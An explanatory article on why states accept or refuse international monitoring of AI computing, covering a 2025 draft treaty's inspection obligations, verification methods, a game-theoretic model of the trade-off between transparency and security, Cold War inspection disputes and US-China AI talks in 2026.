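# Why states accept or refuse international monitoring of AI computing on their territory

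## What it means for a state to accept monitoring of its computers

Proposed international monitoring of AI computing would use inspectors, instruments, records or satellites to gather information about the computers that companies and governments use to build and run artificial intelligence. Its proponents want it as a basis for agreements to limit or slow AI, since a government that promises to hold back will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Arms-control specialists distinguish monitoring, which means gathering information, from verification, which means judging whether a party is keeping its word.

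Most international monitoring of AI computing would need permission from the host state, the state where the computers are located, regardless of who owns or uses them. As of early December 2026, no state appeared to have given any international body that permission. The evidence on why states agree or refuse therefore comes largely from nuclear, chemical and missile inspections, and from recent disputes over chip exports.

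### Compute, AI chips and training runs

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. During a run, chips process very large amounts of text or other data and adjust the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's output. Engineers measure a run by counting its arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and it also requires chips. A workload is any task a set of chips is doing, including training and inference.

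Compute is the processing capacity that AI systems use. It comes mainly from AI chips, which perform vast numbers of multiplications at once. Data centres house thousands of these chips and supply them with large amounts of electricity, cooling and networking. Compute is usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format.

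Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the fullest attempt to turn these quantities into law, with a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training, so they count operations instead. Chips are also easier to inspect than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm in moments, whereas chips are expensive physical objects whose production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a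 type of machine needed to produce them.

An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds can infer a good deal about what it could train. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put those above 10^22 under supervision. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24. By the draft's arithmetic, sixteen H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, on fairly optimistic assumptions. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would pass the upper threshold in under three hours.

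But that knowledge becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so increasingly capable systems can be trained without crossing a fixed threshold. They therefore propose restricting some AI research as well, which makes their treaty far more intrusive than one that only counts chips.

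### How much consent each form of monitoring needs

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) made an early list of ten methods and sorted them by whose cooperation each requires.

| Form of monitoring | Methods | Whose agreement it needs | Ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellite and infrared imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Nobody's in the state under observation | Underground halls, hidden cooling, shell companies, home-made chips |
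| Access-dependent methods | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The host state's | Hidden hardware, doctored logs, work moved to an unregistered firm |
| Hardware-dependent methods | Location tracking built into chips, automatic reports of forbidden use | That of the states and firms that make the chips | Altered chips or firmware, false locations |

A state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known in arms control as "national technical means", would probably work well for finding large sites. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably track one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Satellites are also bad at telling one workload from another. A hot roof and a thick power line show that many chips are busy,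 but give little indication of whether they are training a new model or running an old one for customers.

The groups are also less distinct than a table makes them look. Energy monitoring needs no consent if a spy steals the grid data, but installing devices to measure activity on the grid, the alternative Wasil and colleagues mention, would in practice need someone's permission. Whistleblowers can come forward on their own, but a determined government can cut them off, and the proposed remedy, regular face-to-face interviews with staff, is a form of access. Even satellites work better with the host's help. The Cold War missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union included promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites.

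Hardware-dependent methods, which could shift the decision from the host state to the countries that make chips, are still mostly a hope. Chips already in circulation lack the mechanisms, and their owners could decline to update the firmware. Scher and colleagues adopted an earlier estimate that versions robust enough for use between wary states would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate appeared. Until such methods are ready, monitoring the chips requires access to the building, which the host controls.

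### Host, owner, operator, user and supplier

Suppose a foreign firm owns a data centre in Malaysia and has filled it with American-designed chips. A Chinese customer rents the capacity over the internet, and perhaps a separate company runs the site from day to day. Who has to agree before an inspector can look at it?

Malaysia is the host, and only it can give foreign officials the legal right to enter and to demand answers. The owner controls physical access to the building and bears the cost of any interruption. The operator keeps the logs and knows which customer has which chips. The user in China may never have been to Malaysia, but an inspector checking a training run would be reading that user's code and data. The supplier and the American government have no authority inside the building, but they can attach conditions to the next shipment. In November 2026, the American government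 tightened its limits on this kind of overseas rental.

A promise by one of these parties does not bind the others. Malaysia might sign an agreement while the owner stalls, or the owner might welcome inspectors whom Malaysia refuses to admit. The draft treaty addresses this problem by giving states overlapping duties. Each state is responsible for training by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which would seem to make both Malaysia and China responsible for the run in this example. The draft's restrictions on research are likewise meant to hold every state involved responsible when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

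A data embassy is a harder case, because the host state has given up some of the control that an inspection regime relies on. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed that Estonia could keep copies of important state databases on servers in a Luxembourg data centre, with protections modelled on those of a diplomatic mission. Luxembourg's officials may not enter that space without Estonia's permission. The draft treaty puts the duty to open a suspect site on "the nation in which the site is present", so Luxembourg would be promising access that it could not give without Estonia's consent. AI inspectors would have no interest in Estonia's servers, which hold government registers. But Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign states run data centres in the kingdom under their own law, and any visit to a large AI cluster on those terms would need the consent of two governments.

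### Sovereignty and the stages of consent

A state can refuse international inspectors because of territorial sovereignty, the rule that a state alone exercises governmental power on its own land. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court, held that a state may not exercise its power in another's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. The rule applies to inspectors with official authority to examine records, but not to satellites, because they pass through space, over which no state has sovereignty. The main exception is the United Nations Security Council, which can impose binding measures on a state, though any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them.

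A government consents to a treaty in stages and can stop at any of them. Signing commits it to little. Ratification, usually after a vote in the legislature, makes the treaty binding, but many governments sign treaties they never ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, open for signature since 1996, provides for on-site inspections of areas up to 1,000 square kilometres, but no state has been able to invoke them because the treaty has not entered into force.

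A state that accepts monitoring may also need new domestic laws, since a government can ratify a treaty and still lack the power to make a company admit inspectors. This would matter more for AI than it did for missiles, because private firms own most of the computers. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but passed the statute applying it to American firms only in 1998. Scher and colleagues note that moving privately owned chips into monitored buildings might require the US government to use its power of compulsory purchase and pay compensation.

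Inspection regimes normally let the host state object to individual inspectors, and a host can use that right to weaken a regime while remaining in it. In September 2023, Iran barred several experienced inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, but stayed in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Guards at a site can also refuse inspectors entry despite what diplomats have agreed. Even a state that has granted full access can later withdraw from the treaty. North Korea quit the non-proliferation treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019 from its treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, citing Russian violations.

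Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

### What the draft treaty of November 2025 would ask of a host

No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. They deliberately chose low thresholds, so a milder agreement would cover fewer sites. The draft is useful here because it spells out obligations that most proposals leave vague.

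For a host other than the United States or China, accepting monitoring would first mean accepting those two countries' authority. Under Article III of the treaty, they form the initial Executive Council, where each has a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body runs the inspections under the Council. Article XIV lets the Council amend the treaty by its own consensus, so a signatory such as Malaysia could later be bound by terms it never agreed to. Other parties may send recommendations, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them.

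Under Article V, the host would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, place it in a declared facility and hand over a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours. Broken chips would count as working until they were destroyed under supervision. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

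Article IV covers training. Before any training run above 10^22 operations, the host would report it and supply the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take data away, but the Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during and after training. In the Malaysian example, a Chinese company would show its code to an American official in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government would be answerable for the arrangement.

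Article VI applies to the few states that have relevant factories. Monitoring would begin when a factory makes the processor or its memory and continue until the chip is installed. Factories would have to stop production wherever tracking was not feasible, and the Council could cap the number of chips made worldwide each year.

The most continuous burden comes from Article VII, which requires hosts to accept permanent on-site checks of how the chips are used. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a declared workload to see whether the result matches. Another would let the Council disable chips remotely. If the Technical Body decided it could not tell what a cluster was doing, the host would have to switch the cluster off. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and allow foreigners less physical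 access, an AI version of what arms controllers call managed access. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might see the difference in treatment as unfair.

The monitoring would also cover people. Article IX would require each host to set up or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the forbidden fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview those researchers, with the home state observing, and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

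Article X deals with suspected violations. Hosts would promise not to obstruct other states' satellites and intelligence-gathering or retaliate against whistleblowers, and other parties would offer those whistleblowers asylum. After a challenge, the host would have 24 hours to open a suspect site, and in the meantime officials of another party could search people and vehicles leaving it. To protect hosts, the article limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country and lets the host approve the inspectors. But a challenge needs the Council's consensus, so only the United States and China could block inspections on their own territory. Inspectors must pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, yet the Technical Body must give the United States and China everything it receives. Access that proves a host's compliance could therefore also reveal secrets it wants to keep from either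 country.

The last two obligations have less precedent. Article XII would let parties respond to credible evidence of forbidden work with sabotage, seizure or military strikes, and the target would have agreed in advance not to treat a measured strike as aggression. Article XV allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice, but the departing state must first remove its large clusters and chip-making equipment or wreck them under supervision. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and doesn't make a departing state give up equipment. A state that joined would have much less practical freedom to refuse later than under any earlier arms treaty, which is a reason to hesitate before signing.

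### Which countries hold the compute

The United States and China dominate AI computing. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15 percent as of March 2025. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and the figures are well over a year old in a fast-growing industry, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

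American export controls have since shaped China's share. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times, November 2026). He also said that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s while building up a domestic supply, which he called probably many years behind. As an official defending the controls, he had reason to say so. A count by territory also misses rented capacity. The chips in the Malaysian example would count as Malaysia's even though a Chinese firm uses them.

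If those shares are roughly right, two governments' consent would cover about nine-tenths of the capacity, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues built their Council around them. The remaining tenth still matters a great deal under their rules, because many countries could host a small data centre with a thousand H100s, which on the draft's assumptions could pass the 10^24 limit in about twelve days.

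### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

Pressure for an agreement has come partly from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, ThePrint reported. The letter could not commit any host state to accept monitoring.

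The governments themselves have gone no further than talks. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue and had already held a first session, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stan also quoted the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Such a channel relies on each side to report its own problems and does not require either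 to admit foreigners to its data centres. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, and contact still ran mostly through senior officials.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. No written statement after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The Chinese account, as described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, contained a general promise of more cooperation on AI. During the same trip Trump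 said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Monitoring compute would do little to verify the Shenzhen understanding, since nothing in a data centre shows whether an officer approved a strike. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work in practice.

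## Why being watched is costly: the trade-off between transparency and security

Two governments that would both gain from a limit on AI could still fail to agree on one, because the access needed to prove compliance also gives a rival information it can use. An inspector who checks that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how many working chips the country has and which of them serve its armed forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a mathematical model of this problem and tests it against arms talks from the 1920s to the eve of the Iraq War.

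Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states so often refuse to let each other monitor their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could in principle negotiate whatever outcome their arms race would have produced, and keep the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can dispel that fear by accepting monitoring.

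### A model of two rivals

Two states, A and B, disagree over how to divide something, such as territory or influence. B could build a new weapon, and A wants to prevent that. The thing in dispute is worth 1 in each period. Both states care less about later periods, multiplying the value by a discount factor δ for each period they look ahead, so the total value over all periods is 1/(1 − δ).

In each period, A either offers B a share or takes costly action against B to protect its own position. Invasion, sanctions and an arms race all count as "conflict" in the model. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest secretly in arming. A successful investment becomes public at once. A may or may not detect a failed one, and it never gets a false alarm.

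| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to this one | 0.9, so the whole dispute is worth 10 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt at arming | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| τc | Chance that A detects a failed attempt while B is closed | 0.1 |
| τo | The same chance while B is open to monitoring | Varies |
| Wc | Value of conflict while B is closed and unarmed | 6 for A, 3 for B |
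| Wo | Value of conflict to A while B is open | 6 or more |
| Wn | Value of conflict to B once it has the weapon | 9 |

The example's numbers are illustrative and measure no real dispute. They do satisfy the model's assumptions.

In Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 1, without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A may respond with conflict. In the example, success would raise B's conflict value from 3 to 9. A one-in-ten chance of gaining 6 next period is worth 0.54, well above the cost of 0.1, so B tries to arm. If A tolerates this, B's repeated spending leaves 9.47 of the original 10 to share. But A will accept no less than 6, and B, with good prospects of arming, no less than 3.74. Those demands total 9.74, more than is available, so the two fight or race. They end up with 6 and 3 and destroy the remaining unit, which a deal could save.

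B stays closed here because openness would weaken it in a fight. As Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix, B is not trying to hide its weapons programme, since A already expects it to arm. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of cheating, though American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of cheating before 2003.

### When spying is enough

A "closed" deal relies on whatever A can find out by itself. Under Proposition 2, one exists if and only if

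δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(Wn − Vp) − k

S is the surplus that a deal saves (1 in the example), and Vp is what B gets if A catches it cheating (3 in the example). The left side is the most that A can take away as punishment, weighted by the chance that A finds out B tried to arm, either because the weapon works or because A detects a failed attempt. The right side is B's temptation to arm, which is the gain from arming, weighted by its chance of success and discounted, minus the cost of trying.

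B's temptation to cheat is 0.44. With detection at 0.1, the expected punishment is only 0.17, so B would cheat, and A knows it. Detection would have to reach about 0.43 for a closed deal to hold.

More generally, a closed deal will occur if and only if A's own monitoring is good enough relative to B's temptation to cheat (Corollary 1). That temptation depends on what the deal limits. A skilled nuclear state that promises to keep at most a hundred warheads needs less watching than one that promises to have none, because a hidden bomb would change the balance less.

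### When the host has to open up

If spying falls short, B can let inspectors in and raise detection from τc to τo. Proposition 3 sets two conditions for such an "open" deal. The first is the inequality above with τo in place of τc, except that A may now punish B while B is exposed. The second is

1 + δWo − k + δ[λWn + (1 − λ)Vc] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

where Vc is what B gets if the deal collapses after it has shut the inspectors out, again 3. The left side adds together two ways of breaking the deal. A could turn on B using what its inspectors have learned, or B could expel the inspectors and then arm. (The 1 stands for the current period, which the two have divided before either can renege.) If these temptations add up to more than the whole dispute is worth, no division of it will keep both sides in the deal.

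Suppose first that inspections reveal only whether B is arming. A deal is then always possible, even without perfect detection (Corollary 2), because B loses nothing by opening up and can offer as much access as A needs. This holds however tempted B is to arm, but it assumes that each period is short, so that B can do little arming before A reacts. If λ were 0.2 in the example, even certain detection would not support a deal, because B would have a one-in-five chance of finishing before A could act.

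Now suppose that inspections do leak, and that each unit of added detection shifts r units of conflict value from B to A.

| Leakage (r) | Detection A needs | Detection the deal can tolerate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | Any level | Deal |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.61 | Deal |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | No deal |

Leakage narrows the range of workable inspection from both ends. The ceiling falls because A is more tempted to exploit what it has seen. The floor rises because A would do better in a conflict and so will concede less to B for complying, which makes cheating more attractive to B. At a detection level of 0.5, the two temptations in the second condition add up to 9.90 when r is 1, just under the available 10, and to 10.26 when r is 2. The floor and ceiling meet when r is about 1.3, and above that no inspection regime works.

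Where spying is inadequate, a deal requires a mild enough trade-off between transparency and security (Corollary 3). The appendix extends the model to two states that can each arm and inspect, as the United States and China would. In that version, no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

How much sensitive information monitoring exposes depends on what else a state keeps at the site and on which limit the negotiators choose. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. Inspectors can verify a ban on producing nuclear explosive material by visiting a few large plants, but verifying a ban on turning existing material into bombs could require visiting many military bases to look for a small activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

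### Warships, aircraft and empty storerooms

The powers that negotiated between the world wars agreed to limit large warships but nothing else of importance. The Washington and London naval treaties capped the size, guns and total tonnage of these ships, and naval competition stayed subdued until the mid-1930s. The treaties provided for no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where any spy could see it, and the British Admiralty thought inspection plainly unnecessary. Spies could miss a small excess of tonnage, but this made little difference.

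Limits on aircraft and armies were harder to check. A factory making airliners could soon make bombers, and conscription gave France a large reserve of trained men whom no one could count as soldiers in peacetime. Checking such limits would have taken inspectors, and there was evidence that inspectors could do the job. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and both the British and the French thought this had worked.

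Britain refused to accept the same inspections for itself. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials had a similar worry about the Philippines, where inspections might have shown Japan how weak the defences were.

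These papers are some of the best evidence for the theory, because ministers and admirals were writing for one another and not to impress foreigners. They also show that a host can lose by exposing its weakness to a friendly state, a risk the model leaves out. Britain had guaranteed France against German attack under the Locarno treaty of 1925, and the cabinet feared that inspectors would show the French how weak the guarantee was. France had no wish to attack Britain, but it would have stopped relying on British protection.

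Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers might have avoided inspectors altogether by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, since spies could have checked such a ban. But the powers would then have had to give up lorries. Similarly, satellites could check a halt to all large data centres far more easily than a rule about what the chips inside may do.

### Cold War refusals

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off from the start. In 1951 the CIA estimated who would learn more from mutual inspection and concluded that frequent, unrestricted visits would leave the Soviet Union less able to hide weapons and the United States more exposed. The agency recommended limits on inspection to protect American secrets, even though it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal described the same difficulty from the Soviet side.

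The Soviet Union had some reason to fear being watched. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft could photograph the other's territory. At the time the United States had the weapons for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces but lacked reliable information about where those forces were. *The politics of verification* (Allan Krass, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1985) points out that the flights might have calmed fears of surprise attack, but would also have supplied the information American war plans most lacked.

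In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. This suggests that neither ideology nor habit explained its refusals elsewhere. American support for inspection also had limits. In 1984 the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed a Pentagon proposal to open all military and government sites to chemical weapons inspectors, objecting that it offered terms the United States itself could not accept.

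Coe and Vaynman test Corollary 1 by comparing two attempts to limit nuclear missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze with inspections that the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately disliked. The SALT I agreements of 1972 succeeded without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to satellites. The negotiators also switched from counting missiles to counting silos and submarines, which satellites could see.

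One pair of cases can't separate the effect of better satellites from the effect of a more equal balance of forces, and both would have made agreement easier. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so the improvement after 1964 was in the quality and coverage of the pictures. According to a footnote in the appendix, a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons, and by 1972 it had largely caught up. The arms races in the study account for nearly 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries, but the figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

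### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute over inspection came during the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismometers could often detect an underground explosion from abroad but could not always tell it from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, argued that more than three visits a year would be close to spying.

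Both sides changed their positions considerably on the number of inspections. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three a year in August 1960, against an American suggestion of 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961. Khrushchev offered two or three again in December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, partly because Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had proposed between two and four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the US State Department's account of the talks.

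President John F. Kennedy replied that eight to ten inspections was already a large reduction from the 12 to 20 that the United States had been demanding. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable safeguard against inspectors spying on the way to a site. He admitted he was not sure he fully understood why inspection gave Khrushchev such difficulty. In February 1963 the American demand fell to seven, while the Soviet offer stayed at two or three.

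A record by the CIA director, John McCone, makes it possible to estimate how likely three or seven inspections were to reach a secret test. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File*, McCone describes a meeting that month with William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency. Foster expected 40 or 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thought that intelligence might explain up to half of them. Suppose that 25 remained unexplained and that one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 12 percent chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 28 percent chance. If five of the tremors were tests, three inspections would have about a 50 percent chance of reaching at least one, and seven would have about an 84 percent chance. Real inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, although they might also have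 visited the right place and found nothing. Foster's staff likewise thought that the Soviet Union could hide one small test or a few, but probably not a useful series.

So the four extra visits would have provided considerable assurance, but they seem unlikely to have revealed much more about the Soviet Union than the first three, since each would have covered a limited area and Kennedy was willing to restrict the inspectors' travel. American officials were also flexible about their own figure. Foster would have accepted six while official policy was still ten. Better seismology partly explains why the Americans came down from 20, but Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, treats both final numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could tolerate.

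The number of inspections may not have been decisive. In *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, Kennedy's science adviser complained that the United States lacked a clear position on many other important parts of the treaty. On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to a telegram Averell Harriman sent from Moscow, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The treaty that followed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but permitted them underground. The powers banned the tests they could detect from outside and left out those that required on-site inspections, so the result fits the theory well, though the bargaining fits it less well.

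### Domestic politics

The United States demanded inspections partly to satisfy the Senate, which had to approve any treaty by a two-thirds vote. Kennedy mentioned Congress in the letter to Khrushchev, and administration officials worried about ratification throughout the talks. The Senate approved the treaty without inspections by 80 votes to 19, after the administration assured the Joint Chiefs that they could go on testing underground.

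At least three works titled "The Politics of Verification" look for the causes of failure inside governments. Krass argued that no one could tell how much complaints about verification reflected a wish for enforceable agreements and how much they were a convenient way to avoid any agreement. The negotiating record Krass cites contains 22 American verification proposals, 20 of them with intrusive measures, and 9 Soviet proposals, 6 of them intrusive. But each side sometimes made offers it expected the other to refuse. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at SALT I, recalled that President Richard Nixon had told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known the demand had almost no chance of being accepted.

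*The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later test-ban talks, argues that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw, and so delayed progress towards a complete ban. In a 1999 book on test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton, Gallagher found that the assumptions behind American verification policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement.

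Coe and Vaynman argue that disagreement between hawks and doves over how much monitoring is enough would be harmless if monitoring did not reduce security, because the two governments could simply adopt whatever level their most suspicious hawks demanded. This holds for hawks who would support a well-monitored treaty, but many of the people in these cases did not want the treaty at all. McCone objected that a ban would halt improvements to American weapons, including a fusion bomb that needed six or eight more tests to become even a limited weapon, and that it would not bind China or France. More inspections would not have addressed either objection. Opponents like him can always ask for another safeguard, and the trade-off between transparency and security gives them a respectable reason to do so.

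Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger and more hopeful role in *Enemies in Agreement*, a book published in February 2026. The book counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval makes new ones more likely. A change of leader or a wave of unrest makes rivals less sure of their old opinion of a country. States that used to trust each other informally then hedge by signing agreements with light monitoring. States that expected cheating become willing to risk a deal if it comes with heavy monitoring. The American response to Mikhail Gorbachev, which led to the INF missile treaty of 1987, is the main example of the second route.

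Statistical support comes from Vaynman (2014), a dissertation with the same title. It found that both leadership changes and public unrest made an agreement more likely in data from 1816 to 2007. This is compatible with the earlier model, which assumes that each side knows the other's incentives and so does not allow for changes of mind. Domestic upheaval may help explain when rivals start to negotiate seriously. But for states as wary of each other as the United States and China, Vaynman's route to a deal depends on intensive monitoring, where the trade-off is most severe.

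### A lead that one side expects to keep

A state that expects to win an arms race may not want a deal on any terms. National Security Archive records show that Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s, and senior Pentagon officials favoured continued testing because it would preserve American superiority in nuclear technology. Better inspection procedures would not have changed their minds.

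Coe and Vaynman reply that a state that believes in its superiority should still prefer to secure it through a deal, which costs less than a race. That is true, but the weaker state would have to put its inferiority in writing, which the Soviet Union did not want to do in 1964. In the model, whether a deal is possible and how much detection it needs depend on the surplus it would save. Suppose A comes to expect 6.5 from a race instead of 6, while B still expects 3. The surplus falls by half, and the detection needed for a closed deal rises from 0.43 to about 0.98. If A expected 7 and B expected 4, their expectations would total 11 units in a dispute worth 10, and no monitoring could produce an agreement. The model rules out that kind of shared overconfidence because it assumes that both sides know how a conflict would turn out, but real governments often disagree about this.

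Daley applies this reasoning to a modest AI bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping the models' abilities. Daley thinks this is plausible only while neither country believes that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead in AI is durable and decisive, the country behind would welcome warning and the leader would have no reason to give it. Cold War agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that it could not escape the other's missiles, and an AI race may have no equivalent.

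Weisiger (2024) argues more generally, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, that the details of inspection matter only once leaders believe that failing to agree would have serious consequences. Cold War governments came to believe this only after the Cuban missile crisis, and in early 2024 Weisiger saw nothing comparable in relations among the nuclear powers. On this view, the trade-off between transparency and security explains a good deal about which limits states adopt and how they check them, but only once they want a limit.

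### The missing numbers for AI

Nobody has measured the model's quantities for AI. τc, what a rival can detect without help, is the easiest to estimate. Scher and colleagues estimate which data centres intelligence services could find, which gives a rough idea of τc for buildings. For a forbidden training run inside a permitted building, τc is presumably much lower.

The cost of a secret run, k, can also be estimated from the prices of chips and electricity. But no one knows λ, the chance that a given run succeeds in producing a system that changes the balance of power, and that chance shifts as algorithms improve. The speed of a government's response also matters, because a very large cluster could pass the draft treaty's upper limit within hours. A government that needed weeks to respond would be closer to the case in which even perfect detection fails.

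Estimates of Wn, what a secret winner would gain, range from a few months' commercial advantage to lasting dominance. This makes the surplus uncertain too, because a government that doesn't know what the race is worth can't estimate what it would save by calling it off.

The remaining quantity, r, is the harm done by each added unit of transparency. It may be the hardest of all because it can grow after the parties have signed. Daley's examples involve records that look harmless. A series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures, hiring data and shipping records, even a narrow report might indicate when the next model is due. Better software for spotting forbidden runs would also be better at drawing such inferences, so an advance that raises τo may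 also raise r. Because the inspectors could keep the data, a host deciding what to hand over would have to guess what a rival's future systems might find in it.

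## How monitoring computing differs from monitoring physical goods

Inspectors could locate and count the chips, buildings, power lines and cooling equipment of an AI data centre much as they would the contents of a missile depot. But most proposed limits on AI concern intangible aspects of a data centre's work, namely what the chips compute, for whom, and which data leave the building afterwards. Outsiders mostly cannot observe these.

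Weapons inspectors have a similar problem, but for compute it is much worse on almost every property that matters to them.

| Property | AI compute | Plutonium | Missiles | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a count show compliance? | Only with a limit on chips or capacity | Largely, within measurement error | Yes, with a limit on numbers | For banned agents, but not for ingredients with civilian uses |
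| Does use leave a trace? | Heat and power use at the time, then only records | Particles that last for years | Flight tests that radar can track | Breakdown products that can last for years |
| Can the product be copied? | Yes, in hours or less | No | No | No |
| Must the user be in the country? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the work be split between sites? | Yes, at some cost in efficiency | With difficulty | Parts yes, final assembly rarely | Yes, in small batches |
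| How fast can use change? | Seconds to minutes | Days to weeks, from metal to bomb | Months or years | Days to months |
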